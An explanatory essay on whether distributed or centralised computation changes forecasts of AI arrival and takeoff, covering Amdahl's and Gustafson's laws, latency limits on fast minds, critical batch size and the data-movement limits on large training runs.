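# Whether distributed or centralised computation changes forecasts of AI takeoff timing

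## What is being compared, and how a computing cost becomes a delay

AI takeoff is the period of rapid improvement that many researchers expect around and after the point when AI can do AI research. Forecasts of when it will begin and how fast it will go depend heavily on how much computation developers can put into training a model and how much research they can do with the machines they have. Forecasters often treat computation as a single total. But a developer can gather its chips on one campus, split them between data centres hundreds of kilometres apart, or borrow them from volunteers with home internet connections. It can also use the same total to run a few fast AI researchers or many slower ones. Dividing work makes it less efficient, because the parts must exchange results and some steps cannot start until others finish. The effect on a forecast depends on how long a delay this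 causes.

Where the computers are located probably has little effect on when advanced AI arrives, but limits on working in parallel could matter a good deal to what happens afterwards. A large company that trains across several sites loses some of its compute, but at present growth rates it makes up a modest loss within weeks or months. It may not need to spread out soon anyway. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. It considers training the largest models over the public internet technically feasible, but thinks the developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. The effect on takeoff is more uncertain. Trammell (2026) argued in *Even after R&D is automated,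 parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a huge population of automated researchers speeds up progress only as far as the work can be divided into useful tasks and put back together.

### Arrival and takeoff

Arrival means the date when AI first reaches a stated level, such as automating AI research. Takeoff speed is a separate estimate, and two forecasters who agree on one may disagree widely on the other.

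Writers also measure takeoff in different ways. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. His median was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Others measure from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Davidson's best guess put at less than a year. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that models the risks of advanced AI, measures takeoff by the growth rate of the world economy once human-level AI has matured. A forecast of a "three-year takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure, and much of Davidson's interval falls before the date that another forecaster would give for the arrival of human-level AI.

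### Three arrangements of machines

Single-site training means training one model on machines in one data centre or campus. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Multi-site training uses several large data centres, usually with one owner, connected by dedicated fibre to train one model. Internet training uses many small machines with many owners, connected over the ordinary internet.

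The literature has no settled names for these arrangements. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for training across several clusters and "decentralised" for projects that run on contributions from a community, and they complain that policy discussions often conflate the two. Few writers keep to this distinction. Epoch AI calls a run across a dozen linked data centres "decentralized" in its essay on power, uses the same word for training over home connections of around 60 megabits per second in its analysis of internet training, and elsewhere describes training across several campuses as "distributed". *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "distributed" in an unrelated sense, to mean that many comparably powerful AI systems exist at once, instead of one or a few that dominate. The claims that decentralised training is years behind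 the frontier and that the leading companies already practise it can both be true, because they can refer to different arrangements, so a reader has to check which one the writer means.

Part of the confusion comes from treating location and ownership as the same thing. One firm can use twenty sites, and several firms can rent machines in the same building. Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* applies "decentralized" to large companies' own networks, citing Google DeepMind's first Gemini model, which the company trained across multiple data centres. Google gave up no control by doing so. Distance determines how quickly machines can exchange data, and so how much compute an arrangement wastes. Ownership determines who can start a run, who can stop it and how easily a government could find it. For a forecast of timing, distance matters more; ownership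 matters mainly because it affects how many machines a project can assemble.

### Serial work, parallel work and the cost of communication

Serial work consists of steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step, so adding machines does not shorten it. Parallel work consists of steps that different machines can do at the same time. Training a model involves both. Thousands of chips can process different examples at once, but each update to the model builds on the previous one. Before each update, the chips must synchronise, which means bringing their copies of the model back into agreement.

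How long that exchange takes depends on the connection's bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before data sent from one machine reaches another. At 60 megabits per second, a gigabyte takes more than two minutes to upload, and a faster line cuts that time in proportion. Spending more money does less to reduce latency. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, however many cables a company lays. Bandwidth matters most for jobs that occasionally exchange large amounts of data, and latency for jobs made of many short steps that each wait for a reply.

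Engineers have argued about the limits of parallel machines for about sixty years. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, defended the single fast processor against proposals to wire many processors together. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential, and that designers might halve it but would hardly cut it to a third. Even a perfect parallel machine could then run only five to seven times as fast as a sequential one. His paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name gives the speed-up on *N* processors when a fraction *s* of the original running time is serial:

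speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With *s* = 0.05 and *N* = 1,000, the speed-up is 19.6. Adding more processors can never raise it above 20, because the serial 5% of the job takes the same time however many there are.

Two decades later, results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories appeared to contradict this. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics problems whose serial fractions were between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200 for such fractions. The explanation was that Sandia's researchers did not run the old problem on the new machine. They ran a larger one, with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it take about as long as before. The serial parts, such as loading the program, stayed the same size while the parallel part grew with the machine. If *s′* is the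 serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speed-up = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *s′*

which gives about 950 for *s′* = 0.05 and *N* = 1,000.

The two results differ because 0.05 means something different in each. As *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out, Gustafson measured the serial share as a fraction of running time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses running time on a single processor. A job that spends 5% of its time on serial steps when run on 1,000 processors would spend about 0.005% of its time on them when run on one. With that smaller fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

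Which law fits better depends on what a developer wants from the extra machines. For arrival, Gustafson's law is often the better fit, because AI companies have mostly used more chips to train larger models. Training still has a limit, the critical batch size, which is the amount of data per update beyond which adding more gives sharply diminishing returns. Takeoff looks more like Amdahl's case, because the aim is to get through a given sequence of discoveries sooner, and extra machines speed up only the steps that don't have to wait for one another.

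### The dispute over Amdahl's law and fast takeoff

In the April 2025 post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman, a user of the forum LessWrong, turned this into an objection to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The forecasters had estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage without AI help or more compute, with medians of 19 years for one late stage and 95 for the last. They then divided these times by the speed-up they expected from AI, which was 5 times once it surpasses the best programmers, 25 times once it surpasses the best researchers, and eventually 250 and 2,000 times.

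According to snewman, speed-ups of that size require almost all of the many different activities in AI research to accelerate, from cleaning data to designing evaluations. If AI is vastly superhuman at most of them but gives no help with a few that make up 1% of the work, overall progress can be at most 100 times faster.

One commenter replied that the forecasters' definitions already dealt with this objection. A "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027* does the whole job of the best human researcher, so no activity goes without help. It also exists in many copies and works about 30 times faster than a person. That speed shortens serial work, which extra copies cannot do. If the 1% of work that gains nothing from extra copies is done 30 times faster, the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. Snewman conceded that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the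 milestones. The remaining dispute was over how long it would take to build an AI that good at everything, and whether better judgement about experiments could make up for a shortage of compute to run them. The commenter still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high.

Nobody in this exchange measured anything, and the reply succeeds partly by definition, because a stricter standard for a superhuman researcher means that such a system arrives later. The reply does show that Amdahl's law alone cannot rule out a fast takeoff. It also shows how much depends on the workers being fast as well as numerous. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster still waits just as long for a training run to finish, which limits the gain from speed. Trammell calls this limit the serial depth of experiments, and in his account only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten it. Adding workers in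 parallel brings a separate loss, which forecasting models usually represent with one number, the parallelisation exponent.

### From wasted compute to delay

Many of the costs of dividing a computation take the form of waste: the arrangement needs *p* times as much compute to reach the same result. Turning that into time requires only a growth rate. Suppose that the compute available for the largest training run multiplies by *g* each year. The developer then has to wait until growth has supplied the extra factor of *p*, and

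delay in years = ln *p* / ln *g*

The delay given by the formula does not depend on how much compute advanced AI needs, so two forecasters who disagree about that amount by a factor of a million will still get the same delay if they agree about growth. Davidson uses similar reasoning, approximating takeoff time as a distance divided by an average speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

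| Compute needed, relative to an arrangement without waste (*p*) | Delay at *g* = 5 | Delay at *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 days | 7 days |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 | 1.1 years | 0.66 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 0.85 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

This arithmetic is illustrative. The middle column includes only growth in physical compute. The last column also includes better algorithms, assuming they triple the value of each unit of compute every year. If that value instead doubled about once a year, which is Davidson's rougher figure, *g* would be 10 and a tenfold waste of compute would cause a delay of exactly one year.

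Because the formula is logarithmic, small penalties cause almost no delay, and even very large ones delay arrival by years rather than decades. The delay can also be negative. If a developer accepts a waste factor of 1.5 in order to use twice as many chips, it gains a third more effective computation, which at *g* = 5 brings arrival forward by about two months. A constant penalty has little effect on the length of takeoff, because with steady growth it delays the start and the end equally.

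All of this assumes that capability rises with effective compute. The conversion can be misleading when the obstacle is serial work, because a run that spends most of its time waiting on a slow network link may not finish sooner with more machines. Davidson's framework also leaves out training data and the lag between developing and deploying a system, and more compute doesn't necessarily ease either constraint.

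The other assumption is that growth continues. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, and across that range a tenfold waste of compute means a delay of 1.3 to 1.7 years. Epoch AI's estimate for the longer period since 2010 is similar, at a factor of 4.4 a year.

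Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs may slow, for two reasons. First, part of the growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year according to Epoch AI. It sees little economic sense in runs of more than about nine months, a limit the trend reaches around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold waste of computing power would cause a delay of 1.8 years. Second, the leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder as their share of the total rises. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at about 2.5 times a year. If the largest training runs slowed to that pace, the same waste would cause a delay of 2.5 years.

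Slower growth would lengthen the delay caused by wasted compute, but it would also give developers more reason to distribute training. Epoch AI notes that once training runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by using more chips, including chips in more than one cluster. Distributed training that wastes some compute may therefore raise *g* as well as *p*.

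## Forecasts based on communication and speed inside a mind

An older way to forecast AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then ask when a computer of the same power will become affordable. Most such estimates are based only on the total number of arithmetic operations, so by this measure a million home computers can match one supercomputer.

Totals of this kind mislead when a job involves moving a lot of data. The fastest supercomputer in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the world ranking, is LineShine in Shenzhen. It performs 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second on the ranking's main benchmark, which involves solving a dense system of equations. On a second benchmark, which requires far more data for each operation, it performs 2.2 × 10^16, or 1% as many, and that is the highest listed result on that benchmark. If thinking resembles the second job more than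 the first, a forecast based on arithmetic speed will predict brain-like hardware too early and overestimate how useful scattered machines are.

### Counting messages instead of operations

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, tried to correct for this. The group had reasons to think that communication limits brains. Connections multiply faster than processors as a computer grows, and the group estimated that the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on sending signals. Signals are also easier to count than "operations", since nobody knows in detail how a brain represents its computations.

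TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark builds a large random network of points joined by links, or edges, and picks a starting point. It then times the computer as it finds every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on until it has covered the network. This takes very little arithmetic, so the computer spends nearly all the time fetching data from memory or from other processors.

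A brain cannot run the benchmark, so AI Impacts treated the brain itself as the network. Neurons are the points, the synapses that connect them are the edges, and a synapse that transmits a signal counts as one traversal. The estimate is then a single multiplication:

TEPS ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per second
= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2)
= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

That is 18 to 640 trillion traversals a second, a range that is wide mostly because we don't know exactly how often neurons fire. The best computer of November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached about 24 trillion, near the bottom of the range.

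It was not cheap, though. A billion TEPS cost about 26 cents an hour at the time, which put the brain's equivalent at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts asked when this would fall to $100 an hour, so that the hardware could compete with a well-paid person. The price had to drop by a factor of 47 to 1,700. AI Impacts guessed, with little confidence, that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years:

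4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years, and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years

Counted from 2015, those figures give a date between 2022 and 2028.

AI Impacts did not work out the corresponding date for arithmetic, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $9,500 an hour over three years, and performed about 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second on TOP500's main benchmark. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as one operation instead of one traversal, the brain's equivalent cost $10 to $350 an hour in 2015. At the same rate of improvement, the price would have fallen to $100 an hour between 2011 and 2017. Counting communication instead of arithmetic therefore makes the date about eleven years later.

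The assumed firing rate matters almost as much. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a tempting estimate that assumes every synapse fires 100 times a second, which implies 10^16 operations a second per brain. That capacity would have cost about $5,500 an hour on Sequoia, and the calculated date would move to 2022, the early end of AI Impacts' range. An eleven-year gap is long compared with the weeks or months that wasted compute adds to a modern training run, but it depends on inputs that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

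### How the forecast has fared

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, held the record in May 2023 with 137 trillion TEPS, according to Graph500 (2023), the organisation that ranks computers on this benchmark. Fugaku had reached 204 trillion by June 2025. NVIDIA took first place on the November 2025 list with 410 trillion, using 8,192 of its H100 chips in a commercial data centre in Dallas. The record is well inside the range for a brain, though still below the top of that range. It rose about 17-fold in eleven years, or tenfold roughly every nine years.

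AI Impacts was forecasting price, however, which a record speed does not directly measure. NVIDIA's result is 50 billion TEPS per chip, so matching a brain would take between 360 and 12,800 H100s. To meet the $100 target, an H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour if 360 were enough, and for less than a cent if 12,800 were needed. At $2 an hour, for instance, the brain's equivalent would cost $720 to $26,000 an hour. That is only about 6.5 times cheaper than in 2015, whereas the forecast implied a fall of around 400 times by late 2025. The forecast looks too optimistic on this evidence, but it has not failed outright, because a record attempt is not the cheapest way to buy TEPS and the forecast window runs until 2028.

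Some machines provide TEPS more cheaply, but adding up their scores leaves out the traffic between them. In Graph500's June 2025 list, a single server in Changsha reached 1.8 trillion TEPS, so the scores of ten such servers would add up to the low estimate for a brain. But that server was searching a network of about 67 million points, while a brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. Ten servers that each search a small network are not equivalent to one machine that can search a large one.

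A more basic objection, which AI Impacts partly conceded, is that a machine with a different architecture may have different bottlenecks. AI developers don't have to copy the brain's slow neurons, each with thousands of connections, and have instead chosen designs that suit their chips. Today's models consist mostly of large, regular multiplications, in which a chip can use each number it fetches many times. NVIDIA draws the same contrast between language models, which it calls structured and dense, and the irregular networks used in the benchmark. TEPS is therefore a reasonable measure for simulating a brain connection by connection but a poor one for forecasting the systems that developers actually train, so the eleven-year gap applies only to brain simulation.

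### Depth of thought and breadth of thought

Yudkowsky thought that forecasts based on a hardware threshold were pointless, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. He was interested in how hardware time is used. He used "serial causal depth" to mean the length of a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, and argued that adding depth brings different returns from adding parallel effort.

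A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 sequential steps, even if billions of neurons take part in each step. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. A million sequential steps would take a brain nearly three hours. In a day, a single processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 sequential steps, while a brain could perform fewer than 10^7, although each of the processor's steps is very simple.

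Yudkowsky looked at groups of people to judge the returns on parallel effort. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several young masters advising. The team played far better than its best individual members would have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, Kasparov had about 10^14 synapses, while the team had about 10^18 spread over thousands of people. Yudkowsky attributed the result to the low bandwidth between team members, who could share ideas only in words, so each reader had to rebuild the thought from the description.

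The example is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most of the voters were not strong enough players to contribute much. He added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's public discussions during the game, while the team could not read his thoughts.

Yudkowsky's other evidence came from research. Intel could have afforded twice as many researchers but had not hired them to bring out new chips twice as fast, which suggested that its most valuable discoveries had to wait for earlier ones. (Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.) Science as a whole had added vast numbers of people, yet Yudkowsky saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that he was judging fields he knew only from a great distance, and he offered no measurements.

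Even if human research scales badly, the reason matters more to a takeoff forecast than the fact itself. If discoveries have to come in order, a large population of AI researchers would run into the same limit as a large population of humans. But the cause may instead be human failings, such as scientists defending old theories until they retire, institutions funding the wrong work, and experts being unable to copy their skill into beginners. Yudkowsky found this second kind of explanation more plausible, and it would not apply to AI systems that can duplicate their best member and pass on complete states of mind. The evidence he gathered to show that parallel human effort is weak therefore gives only a loose lower bound on what parallel AI could do. Whether research has a limit regardless of who does it remains a separate dispute.

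He also doubted that faster hardware would be a main driver of an intelligence explosion, because processors had gained little serial speed since 2004. He expected larger gains from algorithms that reach the same conclusion in fewer dependent steps. The distinction between faster steps and fewer steps still applies to language models, which produce text one piece at a time, each depending on those before it.

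Waiting for experiments limits the gain from faster thinking more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky noticed that most laboratories close overnight, while particle accelerators and large telescopes keep running, and he inferred that researchers are the bottleneck in most research. Much AI research now uses expensive chips that run day and night, as the telescopes do, so his inference may hold less well there.

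### Why a fast mind has to be compact

Speed and distance are connected by physics. The faster a mind thinks, the more thinking it could have done while a signal crosses it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of the limits on very large computers, expressed this as a ratio:

*S* = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

For a human brain, the length is about 0.1 metres, signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. For a 1999 microprocessor, *S* was 0.01 or less, so signal delays hardly slowed it. Sandberg estimated *S* at about 3 for the internet, using the same millisecond cycle as for the brain.

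A mind as a whole works more slowly than its neurons, on a scale of a tenth of a second or more. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it, if its signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. In optical fibre the figure is 20,000 kilometres, half the circumference of the Earth. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up.

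| Thinking speed (human = 1) | Time for one step | *S* for two sites 1,000 km apart | Distance at which *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 0.05 | 20,000 km |
| 30 | 3.3 ms | 1.5 | 670 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 50 | 20 km |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 ms | 50,000 | 20 m |

The second row uses the speed that *AI 2027* gives its automated researchers. If every step needs a message from the other site, each step takes 3.3 milliseconds of thinking and 5 of waiting, so the mind runs 12 times faster than a human instead of 30. Faster chips cannot raise this above 20 times human speed, because the delay acts like the serial fraction in Amdahl's law.

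But few minds would need a message at every step, and the brain does not. Sandberg pointed out that people react quickly because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, while slower, higher-level ones intervene to direct them. A much larger mind could add more levels, with fast clusters that communicate only occasionally. Sandberg developed the idea in a later post on planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A machine with the radius of the Earth could synchronise all its parts at only about 25 cycles a second, but it could contain many smaller units that run much faster and exchange results less often.

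Artificial networks also tolerate delays better than brains do. Neurons cannot pause to wait for a late signal, but a digital network can wait for its inputs and then compute the same answer it would have given without the delay. Its chips can work on other requests in the meantime. Distance therefore makes each chain of thought take longer but wastes little computation. The slowdown matters for urgent serial work but hardly at all for a large batch of separate tasks.

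The limit also applies to the size of each mind, not the number of minds. A developer that wants AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster than humans has to keep the parts of each one within about 20 kilometres of each other, which is easy in a single data centre. The developer can still run other copies on other continents.

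## How one training run is divided, and where dividing stops helping

Before a developer can run copies of a model it has to train one, and training is itself a long chain of dependent steps. A language model is a stack of layers filled with weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes the weights by repeating one cycle many thousands of times:

1. The chips pass a batch of text up through the layers and predict each next token (a word or part of a word).
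2. They work back down through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows for every weight whether a small increase would make the predictions better or worse.
3. They synchronise, combining the gradients that different chips have computed from different parts of the batch.
4. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, adjusts the weights, and the next batch begins.

The updates have to happen in order because a gradient is accurate only for the weights at which the chips computed it. Chips that started the next batch early would be correcting a version of the model that had already changed by the time they finished. A second chain runs inside each update, since a layer cannot start until the one before it has finished. (Methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of machines take many steps alone before synchronising, loosen the first chain at some cost.)

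### Four ways to divide an update

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of each update, when they combine their gradients.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. Each group passes its results to the next, so most groups would sit idle if the whole batch moved through at once. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow each other through the layers. With *k* groups and *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is

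(*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1 + *m*)

When eight groups of chips work in sequence, each is idle 88% of the time if the batch is processed as one piece, and 18% of the time if it is split into 32. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this idle time by postponing some of the work to fill the gaps.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic, across chips. Each chip holds a block of a layer's weights and computes only part of the result, so the chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications.

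Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens travel between chips at every such layer.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives formulas for the traffic that each method creates. The table applies them to a simplified model with 100 layers, 121 billion weights and no experts, trained on batches of about 4 million tokens. It assumes 4,096 chips, split 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within each multiplication, as in the training of the language model Falcon-180B.

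| Method | What the chips send | How often | Numbers sent per update | Tolerance of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all the weights | Once per update | 15 trillion | Good, if bandwidth is high |
| Pipeline | Results at the boundary between groups of layers | Whenever a piece of the batch crosses a boundary | 0.7 trillion | Moderate |
| Tensor | Partial results of multiplications | Several times per layer | 144 trillion | Very poor |
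| Expert | Tokens' intermediate results | At every layer with experts | None in this example | Poor |

Dividing the work further with any one method increases the traffic that method creates, so developers combine several. The number of chips they can then use is the product of all the divisions. They keep tensor parallelism on the fastest connections, usually inside one server. Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt run uses only data parallelism between sites and keeps the other kinds within each site.

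### How large a batch can usefully be

Data parallelism can keep occupying more chips only if the batch grows. At first a larger batch is a good trade. The gradient from a small batch is noisy, and doubling the batch makes it accurate enough for the optimiser to reach the same result in about half as many updates. Eventually the gradient is so accurate that more data hardly improves it. The critical batch size, *B*crit, marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, described it with a curve that researchers at OpenAI had proposed in 2018. To reach a given quality with batches of size *B*:

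data needed = minimum data × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

| Batch size relative to critical | Data needed (minimum = 1) | Updates needed (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Training at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum data and so about twice the compute. Compute growing fivefold a year doubles in about five months. Increasing the batch to five times the critical size triples the compute and cuts the number of updates by only 40%.

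The critical batch size is hard to measure because developers don't know in advance how long a run at a given batch size will need to reach the target error. They still have to choose the run's length before it starts, because they normally shrink the optimiser's steps towards the end. Bergsma and colleagues trained models on several amounts of data at each batch size and fitted a curve showing how the error fell. They used the curves to estimate how much data each batch size would have needed to reach the same error. They trained about 400 models with between 111 million and 3.3 billion weights.

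They found that the critical size depends on the amount of data and not on the size of the model. With *D* the minimum number of tokens and the batch counted in sequences of 2,048 tokens, their formula is

*B*crit = 0.0471 × *D*^0.462

The critical batch size therefore grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the dataset's size. With a hundred times as much data, batches can be about 8 times as large, but the run still needs about 12 times as many updates.

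Other evidence supports the exponent. Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured 0.47 with a different dataset and training method. They defined the critical size as the point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, so their batch sizes must be multiplied by five for comparison. An older experiment with the language model BERT is also consistent with the formula, which predicts a critical size of about 12 million tokens for BERT's dataset. The engineers had found no further speed-up when they increased the batch size from 8 to 17 million tokens.

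More recent results fit the formula less well. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no difference in error between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens on a dataset of 10.4 billion tokens. The formula gives a critical size of about 4 million tokens for that dataset, so all the batches were below it, as expected. But the 2-million-token batch, at about half the critical size, should have needed about 1.5 times the minimum data, and the results show hardly any such penalty. The critical size may have been higher with that training method.

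In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted two large collections of training runs with a formula that has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates. The fitted formula also implies that the number of updates needed at a given batch size depends on the dataset and hardly at all on the model. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the formula assumes that model size does not affect the other two terms. Schaipp also distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. Batches can be too small as well as too large, and the range that wastes no more than 5% of the compute spans roughly a factor of four. Nearly all these measurements used the AdamW optimiser, and Schaipp cites evidence that a newer one, Muon, allows larger batches.

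The largest uncertainty is how far the trend extends. Epoch AI applied the formula to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. The largest dataset on which Bergsma and colleagues compared more than two batch sizes had 140 billion tokens, so Epoch AI's estimate extrapolates by a factor of about 14,000 in dataset size.

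### The shortest possible training run

Because the updates are serial, a run has a minimum length however many chips the developer owns:

minimum training time = number of updates × minimum time per update

Suppose a model with 500 billion weights and 100 layers needs at least 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives a critical batch size of roughly 100 million tokens. At that size, the run uses 20 trillion tokens and takes 200,000 updates. Each update requires about four sequential matrix multiplications per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange between chips, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds and the whole run at least 12 minutes.

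No developer could come close to finishing this run in 12 minutes. It involves about 6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and doing them in that time would require around four times the peak speed of the 10-gigawatt cluster that Epoch AI sketched. For a run of this size, the number of chips limits training time long before the chain of updates does. This matters for takeoff as well as arrival, because automated researchers waiting for a model to finish training could shorten the wait a great deal with more chips.

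The minimum matters more as models grow, because the number of updates rises. Epoch AI's 2,000 trillion tokens, divided into batches of 1.1 billion, require 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each update, which is still over a thousand times the 3.6 milliseconds in the example.

### The limits near 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to find the point at which dividing a training run in these ways stops helping. They wrote a program that searches for the smallest cluster able to train a model of a given size in three months, taking into account all four methods and the speed of the connections inside and between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains the results for a wider audience. Division has two limits with different causes.

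Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the lower limit, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for clusters of H100 chips, where efficiency falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. Large matrices keep it busy because the arithmetic grows with the cube of a matrix's side, while the data grows only with the square. Below about 900 rows and columns, the chip spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. Larger training runs push developers towards that size. If data grows in proportion to model size, as is usual, total compute grows with the square of model size, but the work in each update grows more slowly. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs many more chips, and each gets a smaller piece of every update. The smaller pieces also increase the traffic between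 chips relative to the arithmetic.

The older A100 had a slightly higher limit, at 3 × 10^28. The H100 is much faster at arithmetic, but its memory and connections did not improve as much.

Developers can go past this limit by paying for more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that efficiency might then fall with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips. If so, a run ten times beyond the limit would use about 2 to 3 times as many chips as it would at full efficiency. If compute grows fivefold each year, needing those extra chips would delay the run by six to nine months.

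The upper limit, about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, does not yield to spending. Epoch AI calls it the "latency wall", and it is the minimum training time from the previous example applied to a much larger model. Suppose the model has *N* weights and 120 layers, trains on 20*N* tokens in batches of 4 million, and needs 9 microseconds for each multiplication and exchange. Then the number of updates times the minimum for each has to fit into three months:

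(20*N* / 4 million) × (4 × 120 × 9 microseconds) ≤ 3 months

The largest *N* that satisfies this is about 400 trillion. A run of that size consists of nearly 2 billion updates of about 4 milliseconds each. A larger model needs more updates than can be completed in three months, and adding chips will not help.

### Which assumptions move the limits

Both limits depend on the square of the same quantity, which for given chips is

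batch size × length of the run / number of layers

A threefold error in any of these therefore changes the answer about ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simpler estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. The table shows how the lower limit changes with some of the assumptions, and how much later a developer whose runs grow fivefold a year would reach it. The limit in the nine-month row comes from the square rule, and the others come from simulations.

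| Assumption | Limit of efficient training (FLOP) | Later than the baseline by |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: H100 chips, three months | 2 × 10^28 | – |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 1.0 year |
| Nine-month run | about 2 × 10^29 | 1.4 years |
| Fastest links between all chips, not just within a server | 4 × 10^29 | 1.9 years |
| Batches grow as Zhang and colleagues measured | 3 × 10^30 | 3.1 years |
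| Fastest links and ten times shorter latencies | 5 × 10^31 | 4.9 years |
| Batches grow as DeepSeek reported in 2024 | 3 × 10^33 | 7.4 years |

The growth of batch size is the most important of these assumptions, and later evidence suggests that the baseline was too conservative. In the baseline, batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, reaching about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 440 million tokens for that run, or 88 million if the developer will accept only 20% extra data. Either figure would raise the limit considerably, if the trend holds so far beyond the measured range.

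The number of layers is much less certain. The baseline rule comes from one set of models trained in 2022, and nobody had tested whether those models had the best number of layers. A wider model with fewer layers would have a shorter serial chain, but no one knows how much worse it would perform.

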